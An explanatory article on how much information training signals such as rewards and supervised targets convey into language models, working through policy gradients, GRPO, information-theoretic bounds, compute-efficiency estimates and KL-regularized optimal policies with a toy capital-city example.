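# How much of a training signal transfers into learned behaviour in AI systems

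## What it means for a training signal to transfer

Training changes an AI model's behaviour by scoring or correcting its outputs. A *training signal* is whatever provides the score or correction, such as a reward for a right answer, a person's judgement that one reply is better than another, or a text to imitate. The resulting change in behaviour comes partly from the signal and partly from the starting model or the training algorithm. How much of the signal transfers means how much of that change comes from the signal.

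The subject draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts, and on information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. These models learn most of what they know by predicting enormous amounts of text, and developers then adjust them with smaller amounts of targeted training. The *base model* is the model before the stage of training being discussed.

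### Three answers and one reward

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and can give only three answers. Before training, it answers Sydney half the time, Canberra a quarter of the time and Melbourne a quarter of the time. These probabilities are its *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of output $y$ given input $x$. An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete attempt. It is a single word in this example, but in practice it often runs to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Each episode ends with a *reward*, a number that is 1 for Canberra and 0 for anything else. The *pass rate* $p$ is the probability that the policy's output earns a reward of 1, so here $p = 1/4$.

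The *advantage* of an output is its reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward on the same input. Canberra has an advantage of $1 - 1/4 = +3/4$, and the other two cities each have $-1/4$. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the classical definition, which is the value of one action in a given situation minus the policy's average value there. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, point out that the "advantages" now used in language-model training rarely fit this definition and simply set how much each rollout counts in the update.

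### The policy gradient and the supervised step

A model computes its probabilities from adjustable numbers, its weights, written $\theta$. In the example let $\theta$ be three scores, one for each city. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. A *policy gradient* method then raises the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to how well they scored:

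$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $A(x,y)$ is the advantage, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ so that $y$ becomes more likely. The training program samples some outputs, averages the product of the advantage and this direction over them, and moves $\theta$ a small step along the result. For a long text, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term per token. With a single reward at the end, every token gets the same advantage, whether or not it was useful.

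In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer supplies a target text, and each step makes its tokens more likely. This requires no samples from the model and no score for its outputs. When a softmax converts the model's token scores into probabilities, each step raises the target token's score by one minus its current probability and lowers every other token's score by that token's own probability, per unit of step size (*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, 2026). The table shows these changes for Canberra.

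| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in score: supervised step toward Canberra | −0.50 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Change in score: policy-gradient step, on average | −0.125 | +0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| Change in score: one episode that answers Sydney | −0.125 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 |

On average, the policy-gradient step is exactly a quarter of the supervised one because the model gives Canberra a probability of a quarter. In general, the ratio equals the target's probability. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrote the supervised step as a policy gradient that rewards only an exact match with the target, and found an extra factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ in front. Supervised training therefore pulls harder toward target text that is less likely under the current policy.

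They then cancelled the factor by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gave that token, and trained with and without this correction on the same pool of 100,000 worked maths solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model from Alibaba, gained an average of 2.09 points across five maths benchmarks with ordinary fine-tuning and 15.66 points with the corrected version. Benchmark accuracy in one subject is a narrow measure, but the texts were the same in both runs, and most of the 15.66-point gain came from changing one weighting factor.

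The two kinds of step differ in ways the averages in the table don't show. Every supervised step contains the word "Canberra". When the model answers Sydney and earns nothing (the bottom row), the update lowers Sydney and raises the other two cities by equal amounts, because a zero for Sydney doesn't show which of them is right. Canberra becomes more likely than Melbourne only after the model has tried one of the two. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient in which the outputs come from a teacher instead of the model and the advantage is always 1.

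### GRPO

Nobody knows the average reward on a prompt in advance, so a training program has to estimate it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, samples a group of $G$ outputs to one prompt and scores each against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

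Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Say the model answers four times: Sydney, Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Canberra gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If no answer in the group is Canberra, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. When each answer has a 25% chance of being Canberra, this happens in 32% of groups of four but only 1% of groups of sixteen. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, used groups of sixteen, with 32 questions and so 512 outputs per training step. GRPO also clips the objective, so that one update gains little from changing an output's probability beyond a set ratio, and subtracts a penalty for moving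 away from a reference model.

Many implementations now leave out the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Without it, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, for groups of $G$ outputs, the average step is then exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of the pass rate, which is three quarters of the ideal step in groups of four. The step is too small because each output's own reward is included in the mean subtracted from it. Subtracting the mean of the *other* outputs' rewards instead multiplies the advantages by $G/(G-1)$, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, and this corrects the shortfall.

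### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a random quantity:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin flip, or about 0.69 nats. The policy in the example has an entropy of $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1.5$ bits.

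*Mutual information* is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Let $R$ be the reward rule, meaning which of the three cities earns the point, and imagine an onlooker who considers all three equally likely. The onlooker's uncertainty is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If the model answers Sydney, the reward is 1 with probability 1/3, which leaves no uncertainty, and 0 with probability 2/3, which leaves two candidates and one bit of uncertainty. On average 0.67 bits remain, so the reward carries about 0.92 bits about the rule. A reward that is either 0 or 1 can carry at most one bit, and *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, uses this limit to estimate how much information a policy gradient can absorb per episode.

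*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the base model answers Canberra a quarter of the time, and training continues until the model always does. The KL divergence of the new policy from the base model is then $\log_2\frac{1}{1/4} = 2$ bits. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the base model answers Sydney half the time and the new policy never does.

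GRPO also penalises KL divergence, though not always from the base model. In a 10,400-step run, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift but did not keep it close to the starting model.

### Information, distance and counterfactual effect

"How much transfers" can mean how many bits about the reward rule end up in the weights, which is the mutual information between $R$ and the trained $\theta$. It can also mean how far the policy moved, which KL divergence measures. Or it can mean the *counterfactual effect of the reward*, which is the difference in behaviour between models trained identically except for the reward. People easily confuse these meanings, and they can give very different answers.

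Suppose the designer in the example has two answer keys, a current one and one from before 1927, when Melbourne was still the seat of government. The designer picks a key by coin flip and trains the model until it always gives the answer that earns the point. With the current key, the policy moves 2 bits, but the weights can hold at most one bit about the rule, because the only unknown was the result of the coin flip. If the base model had given Canberra and Melbourne a probability of 1 in 1,024 each, the policy would have moved 10 bits, and the information about the rule would still have been one bit. If the designer had owned only the current key, the policy would have moved just as far, but the weights would have held no information about the rule.

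That last case is partly a result of how mutual information is defined. Calculating it requires a list of rules the designer might have used, with a probability for each, and the result changes with the list. Every estimate of how many bits a reward conveys depends on such a list, even if the list is unstated.

The single bit still determines what the model ends up answering. The current key produces a model that always answers Canberra, and the outdated key produces one that always answers Melbourne. The counterfactual effect on Canberra is therefore as large as it can be, 100% against 0%. The effect on Sydney is zero, even though Sydney fell from half of all answers to none, because the outdated key would have removed it too. Somebody who compared the model only before and after training would probably miss this and credit the current key. A key that rewarded Sydney would have kept it,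 so the counterfactual effect also depends on which other reward one compares with. Experimenters who train a second model on random rewards have picked one comparison among many.

A training step can also leave plenty of information in a model without visibly changing its behaviour. If the model answers Canberra once and earns the point, the update might be so small that the probability of Canberra rises only from 25% to 25.01%. Anyone who compared the three scores before and after would see that only Canberra's had risen and would know the rule for certain, but no user would notice the change.

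### What else shapes the result

Developers use training signals to set a model's manners and limits as well as its skill at maths. *DeepSeek-R1* describes rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the required tags, and a later reward for staying in one language, added after the model began to mix English and Chinese. For harmlessness, the company trained a separate scoring model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used its scores as rewards. The counterfactual effect of these rewards matters in practice. A better reward may remove an unwanted behaviour that came from the reward, but work on the reward is wasted if the behaviour came from the base model or the algorithm and would have appeared under any sensible reward. Similarly, if a model acts safely for reasons unrelated to the safety labels, the developer has no assurance that the labels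 will work on the next model.

DeepSeek's results show how hard it is to attribute a behaviour to training. The company trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, on correctness and format rewards alone. During training, the model's answers grew longer and included more self-correction ("wait"). The report presents both changes as products of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave the base model 500 maths questions and found that it already produced a fair amount of self-correction before any reward. R1-Zero did this more often, so training amplified an existing habit.

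They traced part of the growth in length to the algorithm. In their formulation, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. The policy therefore drifts toward long wrong answers, even though the reward doesn't favour length. When they removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

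Even the wording around a question affects a model's score. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five maths benchmarks when Liu and colleagues gave it the bare questions, and 0.0% when they put the same questions in DeepSeek's prompt template. A training run that starts from the template can therefore show a large gain by recovering what the model could already do without it.

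### Parameterisation and LoRA

A *parameterisation* is the way adjustable numbers map to a policy, and the same policies can be parameterised in several ways. Chi and colleagues describe two. In the direct one, the numbers are the probabilities themselves, and each step ends by projecting them back to values that sum to one. In the other, the numbers are scores that pass through a softmax, as in the example above. If both start at the same policy and take one small average step with Canberra rewarded, Sydney and Melbourne lose equal amounts of probability under the direct parameterisation, but Sydney loses six times as much as Melbourne under softmax. The same reward and starting policy can therefore lead to different policies after one step. Language models use softmax outputs on top of billions of other weights, so their parameterisation is far more complicated than either.

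LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a parameterisation that developers choose mainly to save memory. It freezes each large weight matrix $W$ of the model and adds a small trainable product, $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling constant. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, and together they hold 8,192 numbers; at rank 8 they hold eight times as many. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, Thinking Machines count about 3 million trainable numbers at rank 1. The rank determines how many numbers training can adjust, so an experimenter can lower it to find out how few a given signal needs.

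## Theory: how many bits a reward can carry

### Deriving the bound

A reward can affect a model only through the updates it changes, which limits how much a training run can convey about the reward rule. Imagine an onlooker who knows everything about a run except the rule $R$. Let $U$ stand for what the onlooker knows: the starting weights, the order of the prompts and the random numbers that the program uses to sample outputs. Assume the developer fixed all of this without regard to $R$. The first output then depends only on $U$. Its reward, $r_1$, changes the weights, which changes the second output, and so on. After $n$ episodes the weights $\theta$ are a function of $U$ and the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, so

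$$I(R;\theta \mid U) \;\le\; I(R; r_1,\dots,r_n \mid U) \;\le\; H(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid U) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(r_i \mid U)$$

The first inequality is the data-processing inequality, by which no calculation on data can add information about where the data came from. The second holds because the rewards can't carry more information than their own entropy. The third holds because the entropy of several rewards together is at most the sum of their individual entropies.

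This limit holds even though one update changes billions of weights, because the program computes the direction of the change, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, from the model and its output. The rule affects only the number that multiplies this direction. In principle, anyone who had $U$ and the list of rewards could repeat the run and get the same weights. For a run on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, Thinking Machines put the total at no more than 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, so a small LoRA might be enough to store it.

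The entropy of the rewards is only an upper bound on the information they carry about which answers are right. A reward decided by a fair coin flip has one bit of entropy but carries none of this information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rewards drawn independently of the input, the output and everything earlier in the run. The proof compares two runs that share the same random draws but have different answer checkers. Because neither run uses its checker, the two match at every step.

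The bound also depends on the assumption about $U$. If a developer picks prompts to suit the rule, or decides when to stop training by watching test scores, the weights receive information that the sum over rewards does not count. The same reasoning applies one step earlier, when a designer turns aims into a reward rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a designer who describes the true aim in a message of $k$ bits, which the agent uses to build its reward function. That function can carry at most $k$ bits about the aim.

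### Bits per episode

For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Strictly, $p$ is the probability the onlooker assigns to the output earning the reward. The pass rate is a reasonable substitute if the onlooker knows how often the model succeeds but not which outputs are right. If a developer instead shows the model the right answer, and the model had given that answer probability $p$, the answer conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits.

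| Pass rate $p$ | Average bits from one 0-or-1 reward, at most | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

The top row roughly describes an untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Seeing the correct token would give the model 16.6 bits, while a reward for its guess gives it almost nothing. At a pass rate of 0.001, seeing the answer still gives nearly a thousand times as many bits as the reward.

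A reward can't carry more information than the right answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the reward. The bottom row seems to show otherwise only because the reward column averages over success and failure, while the answer column covers only the case where the answer is the one with probability $p$. The Australian example allows a fair comparison. For an onlooker who shares the model's initial beliefs (Sydney 50%, Canberra 25%, Melbourne 25%), learning the right answer is worth 1.5 bits on average, while a reward for a sampled answer is worth $0.5 \times H(0.5) + 0.25 \times H(0.25) + 0.25 \times H(0.25) \approx 0.91$ bits. With only two possible answers, the amounts would be equal, because ruling out one answer reveals the other.

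How unfavourable the table is for reinforcement learning also depends on how long a model spends in each row. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of compute, three quarters of the compute needed to get from 0.00001 to 0.1 goes to episodes that carry less than a tenth of a bit each. But scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and performance, mostly describe the error in predicting text, and pass rates may not follow the same pattern. When the pass rate is close to 1, it may be more natural to count tenfold falls in the failure rate, from 10% to 1% to 0.1%. Rewards carry little information there too, because $H(p)$ is symmetric, but by then the model has little left to learn about the task.

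### Rare successes

One objection to these averages is that confirming a one-in-a-million solution ought to change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. This is true, and the formula already allows for it. At a pass rate of 0.001, a success conveys 10 bits, as much as seeing the answer, and a failure conveys 0.0014 bits. Weighted by how often each happens, they come to 0.011 bits. The successful episode is as informative as a worked example, but the model needs about 1,000 attempts on average to produce one. (A low pass rate also shrinks the average gradient, which is a separate problem.)

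*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) gives an exact count for a checker that can only accept or reject a complete answer. If the answer is $k$ bits long and every possibility is equally likely, a learner needs $2^k - 1$ checks to be certain of finding it, or 1,023 checks for a 10-bit answer. With only 99 checks and a final guess, the learner finds the 10-bit answer with probability 100/1,024, just under 10%. One well-chosen bit from another source roughly halves the number of checks needed, which is why it is appealing to start with easier, related tasks.

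Yueksel also points out that an exact check is more useful than its one bit suggests, because an accepted answer is itself the output the learner needs. Similarly, when an episode succeeds in reinforcement learning, the training program can make the complete text that the model wrote more likely, even though the reward only scores that text.

### Groups of outputs and rewards for steps

The limit of one bit applies to a single 0-or-1 reward at the end of an episode, so developers can raise it by using more rewards or richer ones. The rewards for a group of outputs to the same prompt carry more information than a single reward, though usually less than one bit per output. Suppose a maths problem has one right answer and the program grades only the final answer. If a group contains $M$ different final answers, either one of them is right or none is, so there are $M+1$ possible patterns of rewards,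 which carry at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. Sixteen outputs with sixteen different answers carry at most 4.1 bits, and sixteen outputs that share three answers carry at most 2. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, makes the update less noisy but adds no information, because the average is computed from the same rewards.

Rewarding individual steps raises the limit. If a grader marks each of 100 steps right or wrong, the marks can carry up to 100 bits. They carry that much only if each step is equally likely to be marked right or wrong whatever the other marks are, and marks on consecutive steps of an argument are rarely that independent. A finer scale for the final score also raises the limit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but most of its digits would be noise or predictable from the leading ones.

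Dropping problems that the model always or never solves also helps, because it keeps $p$ away from 0 and 1. Games against an evenly matched opponent keep $p$ near one half automatically, so each result carries close to a full bit.

### Bits per unit of compute

A reinforcement learning episode can be thousands of times longer than a single token of training text, so comparing them per example makes reinforcement learning look more efficient than it is. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared them per unit of compute in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, or about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is. Later in pre-training, the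 model can predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits.

For reinforcement learning, Ord assumes episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, based on the 12,000 to 23,000 tokens that versions of DeepSeek-R1 used on competition maths problems. One bit at the end of such an episode is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Long software tasks may take a million tokens, which would give less than 0.000001 bits per token. By these figures, pre-training offers between tens of thousands and a few million times more information for the same number of tokens. Ord's overall range is 1,000 to 1,000,000. These are all rough estimates, and the million-token episode is a guess about the length of tasks at the edge of what OpenAI's o3 could do in 2025.

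The bound limits how much a model could learn, but a model may learn much less than it receives. Ord checks the pre-training estimate against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ training tokens. At roughly 30 bits per parameter, that is 3 bits of storage for each token, so the model could have stored all the information estimated to be available, though this doesn't show that it did. Still, pre-training would have to waste nearly all of its information to fall to the ceiling for million-token episodes.

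*How well does RL scale*, a follow-up by Ord from the same month, links the shortage of information to the returns on compute. Using OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, he estimates that raising a maths benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute, or 100 times more compute when the model answers. Ord also attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to longer answers, though he finds a notable gain from training at a fixed answer length. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply published by Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, calls the analysis useful but suggests that both claims may be overstated.

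A reader's comment under Ord's follow-up points out that needing more compute per bit does not by itself explain a lower slope in returns. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute per bit throughout training, a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute shifts sideways but keeps its slope. The slope falls only if the bits per unit of compute keep falling during training, which could happen if episodes get longer. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. A gain that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then have half the slope. This might explain part of Ord's pattern, but the explanation depends on how episode length changes, not on the initial difference in compute per bit.

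### When a few bits are enough

Despite these figures, reinforcement learning often works quickly. Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that initially solved 2.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After 500 training steps with correct rewards, it solved 82% on average. Because the rewards carry so little information, either training must use this information efficiently or the task must require very little of it.

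Both are plausible. Nearly every bit in pre-training concerns how some text continues, including the exact wording of hasty comments on a discussion board (Ord's example). A reward concerns only whether an output passed. If the model can already do most of a task, a few such bits may be enough for it to learn the rest. Suppose a base model has eight ways of approaching a type of problem and only one is reliable. Three bits are enough to identify the reliable one, yet the choice can change thousands of tokens in every answer the model gives afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats designing an efficient learner as a question of which information it should seek and retain, as well as how much.

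The number of bits a task needs therefore depends on the starting model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives the exact number for an idealised environment with $n$ states and $m$ possible actions in each. If every policy is equally likely to be the best, learning which one is best conveys $n \log m$ bits. With 20 states and four actions, that is 40 bits, so a learner starting from nothing needs at least 40 informative 0-or-1 rewards. A learner that already knows the best action in 17 of the states needs only 6 bits.

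This argument is consistent with the limit of $H(p)$ bits on what a 0-or-1 reward can carry. Its claim that few bits need not mean little change in behaviour is correct, as the example of the two answer keys showed. Ord's practical conclusion follows only if the tasks developers care about require many bits of information that the base model lacks, which varies from task to task.

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct outputs provides no more information about the reward rule than a policy gradient does, even though it trains on every token instead of using one reward per output. The model wrote the outputs itself, so they convey only that they passed. This is at most $H(p)$ bits per attempt, and less if the developer discards the failures. Policy gradients often do better in practice, but this doesn't count against the bound, because both methods use the same limited information in different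 ways.

The few bits in a reward include some noise, because every token of a successful answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. The bits also carry information about the reward rule, which may differ from the task the designer intended.

The bound is a serious obstacle for skills that the base model lacks. Suppose a learner had to find the meanings of 50,000 words by trial and error, with 50,000 candidate meanings for each. That requires about 780,000 bits. At a pass rate of 0.001, the learner would need at least 68 million episodes to get them, while a dictionary would supply the same information in one reading. Developers now give models extra text about a type of task before they begin to reward it.

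Ord similarly suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds by producing great skill in a narrow area, such as Go or competition maths, while pre-training spreads its many bits over every subject people have written about. He expects models trained mostly with rewards to show fewer unplanned abilities. The bound alone can't establish this hypothesis about breadth, because a few bits could in principle select a habit that is useful everywhere.

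### Choosing among finished runs

Developers often train several models and keep the best one. This choice conveys information about the reward rule or the test, even if the training itself conveyed none. With $N$ finished runs, the chosen weights are determined by the runs and the index of the chosen run. That index has an entropy of at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so by the data-processing inequality the selection adds at most that much information. Saved checkpoints also count as candidates, so choosing the best checkpoint from 16 runs with 50 checkpoints each means choosing among 800 candidates, which adds at most about 9.6 bits.

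A few bits of selection can raise accuracy more than a whole training run. Mao and colleagues trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint 16 times on a fixed set of responses with random rewards. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to an average of 18%, but the best run reached 80%. Choosing the best run instead of a random one therefore raises expected accuracy by 62 percentage points, though a choice among 16 runs conveys at most 4 bits.

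Those bits were valuable because the runs had turned out so differently. If all 16 had finished at 18%, choosing among them would have gained nothing. Here too, the information only determines which run is kept, and the behaviour comes from the starting model and chance differences in training. Mao and colleagues therefore count selection and stopping rules as part of the supervision, and they measure the effect of random rewards by the average gain. If a paper reports only its best run, readers can't tell how much the reward contributed and how much came from the choice.

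### Delivered and usable information

The bound assumes a learner that can make perfect use of whatever it receives, and real networks fall short. Yueksel measured by how much. He built puzzles around a hidden string of zeros and ones, in which the learner sees some combinations of the hidden digits and has to work out a target of $k$ bits. Because the puzzles are simple, he could calculate exactly how many bits the clues deliver. He compared this with the number a trained network used:

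$$\text{bits used} = k + \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct target} \mid \text{clues})\big]$$

A network scores zero if it guesses blindly, giving the correct target a probability of $2^{-k}$, and $k$ if it is always certain and right.

A two-layer transformer with 400,000 parameters used nearly all the information in the clues when the hidden string had 5 digits. The share fell to 84% with 6 digits, 49% with 7 and 14% with 8. With 11 digits, it used none of the 7 bits delivered. In the 8-digit puzzles, it needed about 21 guesses, while a perfect reasoner would have needed fewer than two. More training recovered some of the missing bits in a related test, so the shares partly reflect the training budget. These were tiny networks trained from scratch on artificial puzzles, and a large pre-trained model may do far better or fail in other places. Even so, a learner can use all or none of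 the same number of bits, depending on how hard they are to decode.

A model can also improve without receiving any new information in this sense. The text of a maths problem already determines its answer, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being told it. Mao and colleagues use the term *$\mathcal{V}$-information* for the information that a limited family of predictors can extract from data. Training can increase it by rearranging what the model already computes, while the ordinary mutual information stays the same. The bound limits how much a model can learn about the reward rule, but not how much it can improve at the task.

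### Policy Information Capacity

Researchers had already used mutual information to study rewards before the recent debate about language models. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, wanted to predict how hard a reinforcement-learning task would be without training anything on it. They kept the reward rule fixed and treated the policy's parameters as the unknown. If $S$ is the total reward in an episode and $\Theta$ is a random setting of the parameters, the measure is

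$$I(S;\Theta) = H(S) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(S \mid \Theta = \theta)\big]$$

The capacity is the entropy of rewards across all policies minus the average entropy of rewards under each policy. It is high when different policies earn different rewards and each policy earns much the same reward every time. Subtracting the second entropy removes variation that the policy doesn't control, so a reward decided by coin toss has a capacity of zero even though its entropy is above zero. To estimate the capacity, the researchers drew many parameter settings at random, ran each for many episodes, sorted the rewards into bins and computed the two entropies.

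In a toy problem, the capacity fell from 0.087 to 0.064 to 0.050 as the number of correct moves required in a row rose from one to three, and the average score of random policies also fell. For a harder test, the researchers ran 56,000 random policies for 1,000 episodes each on twelve standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole. They also introduced a variant that replaces the total reward with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal, where episodes with higher rewards are more likely to count as optimal. This variant had a correlation of 0.81 with the average performance of real training algorithms, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the rewards. The original measure tracked the algorithms' performance less well than the variant did.

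Furuta and colleagues say the main limitation is that the measure depends on the distribution of $\Theta$. In the three-move version of the toy problem, they shifted the centre of that distribution while leaving the task and its reward unchanged. The variant's value dropped for the unfavourable starting points, and training from them was slower. The measure therefore describes a reward together with a region of policies around the starting point, and it can become inaccurate as training moves the policy out of that region.

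## Theory: how far rewards move a policy and how much of the designer's aim they convey

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many training programs subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. A short calculation then gives the policy that training would ideally reach. For one prompt, let $\pi_0$ be the base model's policy, $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$, and $\beta$ the price of each nat of KL divergence. Training maximises

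$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

and the policy with the highest $J$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This policy multiplies the base model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z$ makes the results sum to one. To see why it is the best policy, take the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and rearrange it to get $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into $J$ gives

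$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $J$ is highest at $\pi = \pi^*$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which writes the KL penalty coefficient as $1/\beta$, also uses this proof to show that any other policy has a $J$ below the maximum by exactly that coefficient times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

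*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the weight of the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check. It also notes that practical algorithms, including GRPO, only approximate the KL-regularized objective, so a real run may end at a policy other than $\pi^*$.

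With a 0-or-1 reward, the formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the base model's pass rate is 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the odds rise to about 0.82 and the pass rate to about 0.45. The KL divergence from the base model is then $0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.1} + 0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.9} \approx 0.41$ nats. The table compares this case with other values of $\beta$ and with a much weaker base model.

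| $\beta$ | Pass rate, starting from 0.1 | KL (nats) | Pass rate, starting from 0.001 | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 0.96 | 6.43 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the weaker model hardly changes, even though the reward is the same. At $\beta = 0.1$, it succeeds nearly every time but has moved almost three times as far as the stronger model.

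The reward raises the probability of every successful output by the same factor, so it changes how often the model succeeds but not the relative frequencies of its successful outputs. If the base model's correct solutions used algebra nine times as often as geometry, the ideal policy's will too. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ approaches the base model restricted to its successes. The KL divergence of this limiting policy from the base model is $\ln(1/p)$ nats, where $p$ is the base model's pass rate, or 2.30 nats for a pass rate of 0.1. This is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that always succeeds.

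Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* describes rejection sampling, a way to sample from $\pi^*$ without any training. A program draws an output from the base model, accepts it with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, and tries again if it rejects it. In the worked case, the program accepts every success and 13.5% of failures. About 45% of the accepted outputs are then successes, and each accepted output takes 4.5 draws on average.

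### Picking the best of n outputs

A simpler way to raise the reward without training is to sample $n$ outputs from the base model and keep the one that scores highest. This best-of-$n$ policy satisfies

$$D(\pi_{\text{best of } n} \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\le\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ the bound is about 1.84 nats. To derive it, let $u$ be the share of the base model's outputs that score lower than a given output. If there are no ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for the base model, while the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is therefore

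$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

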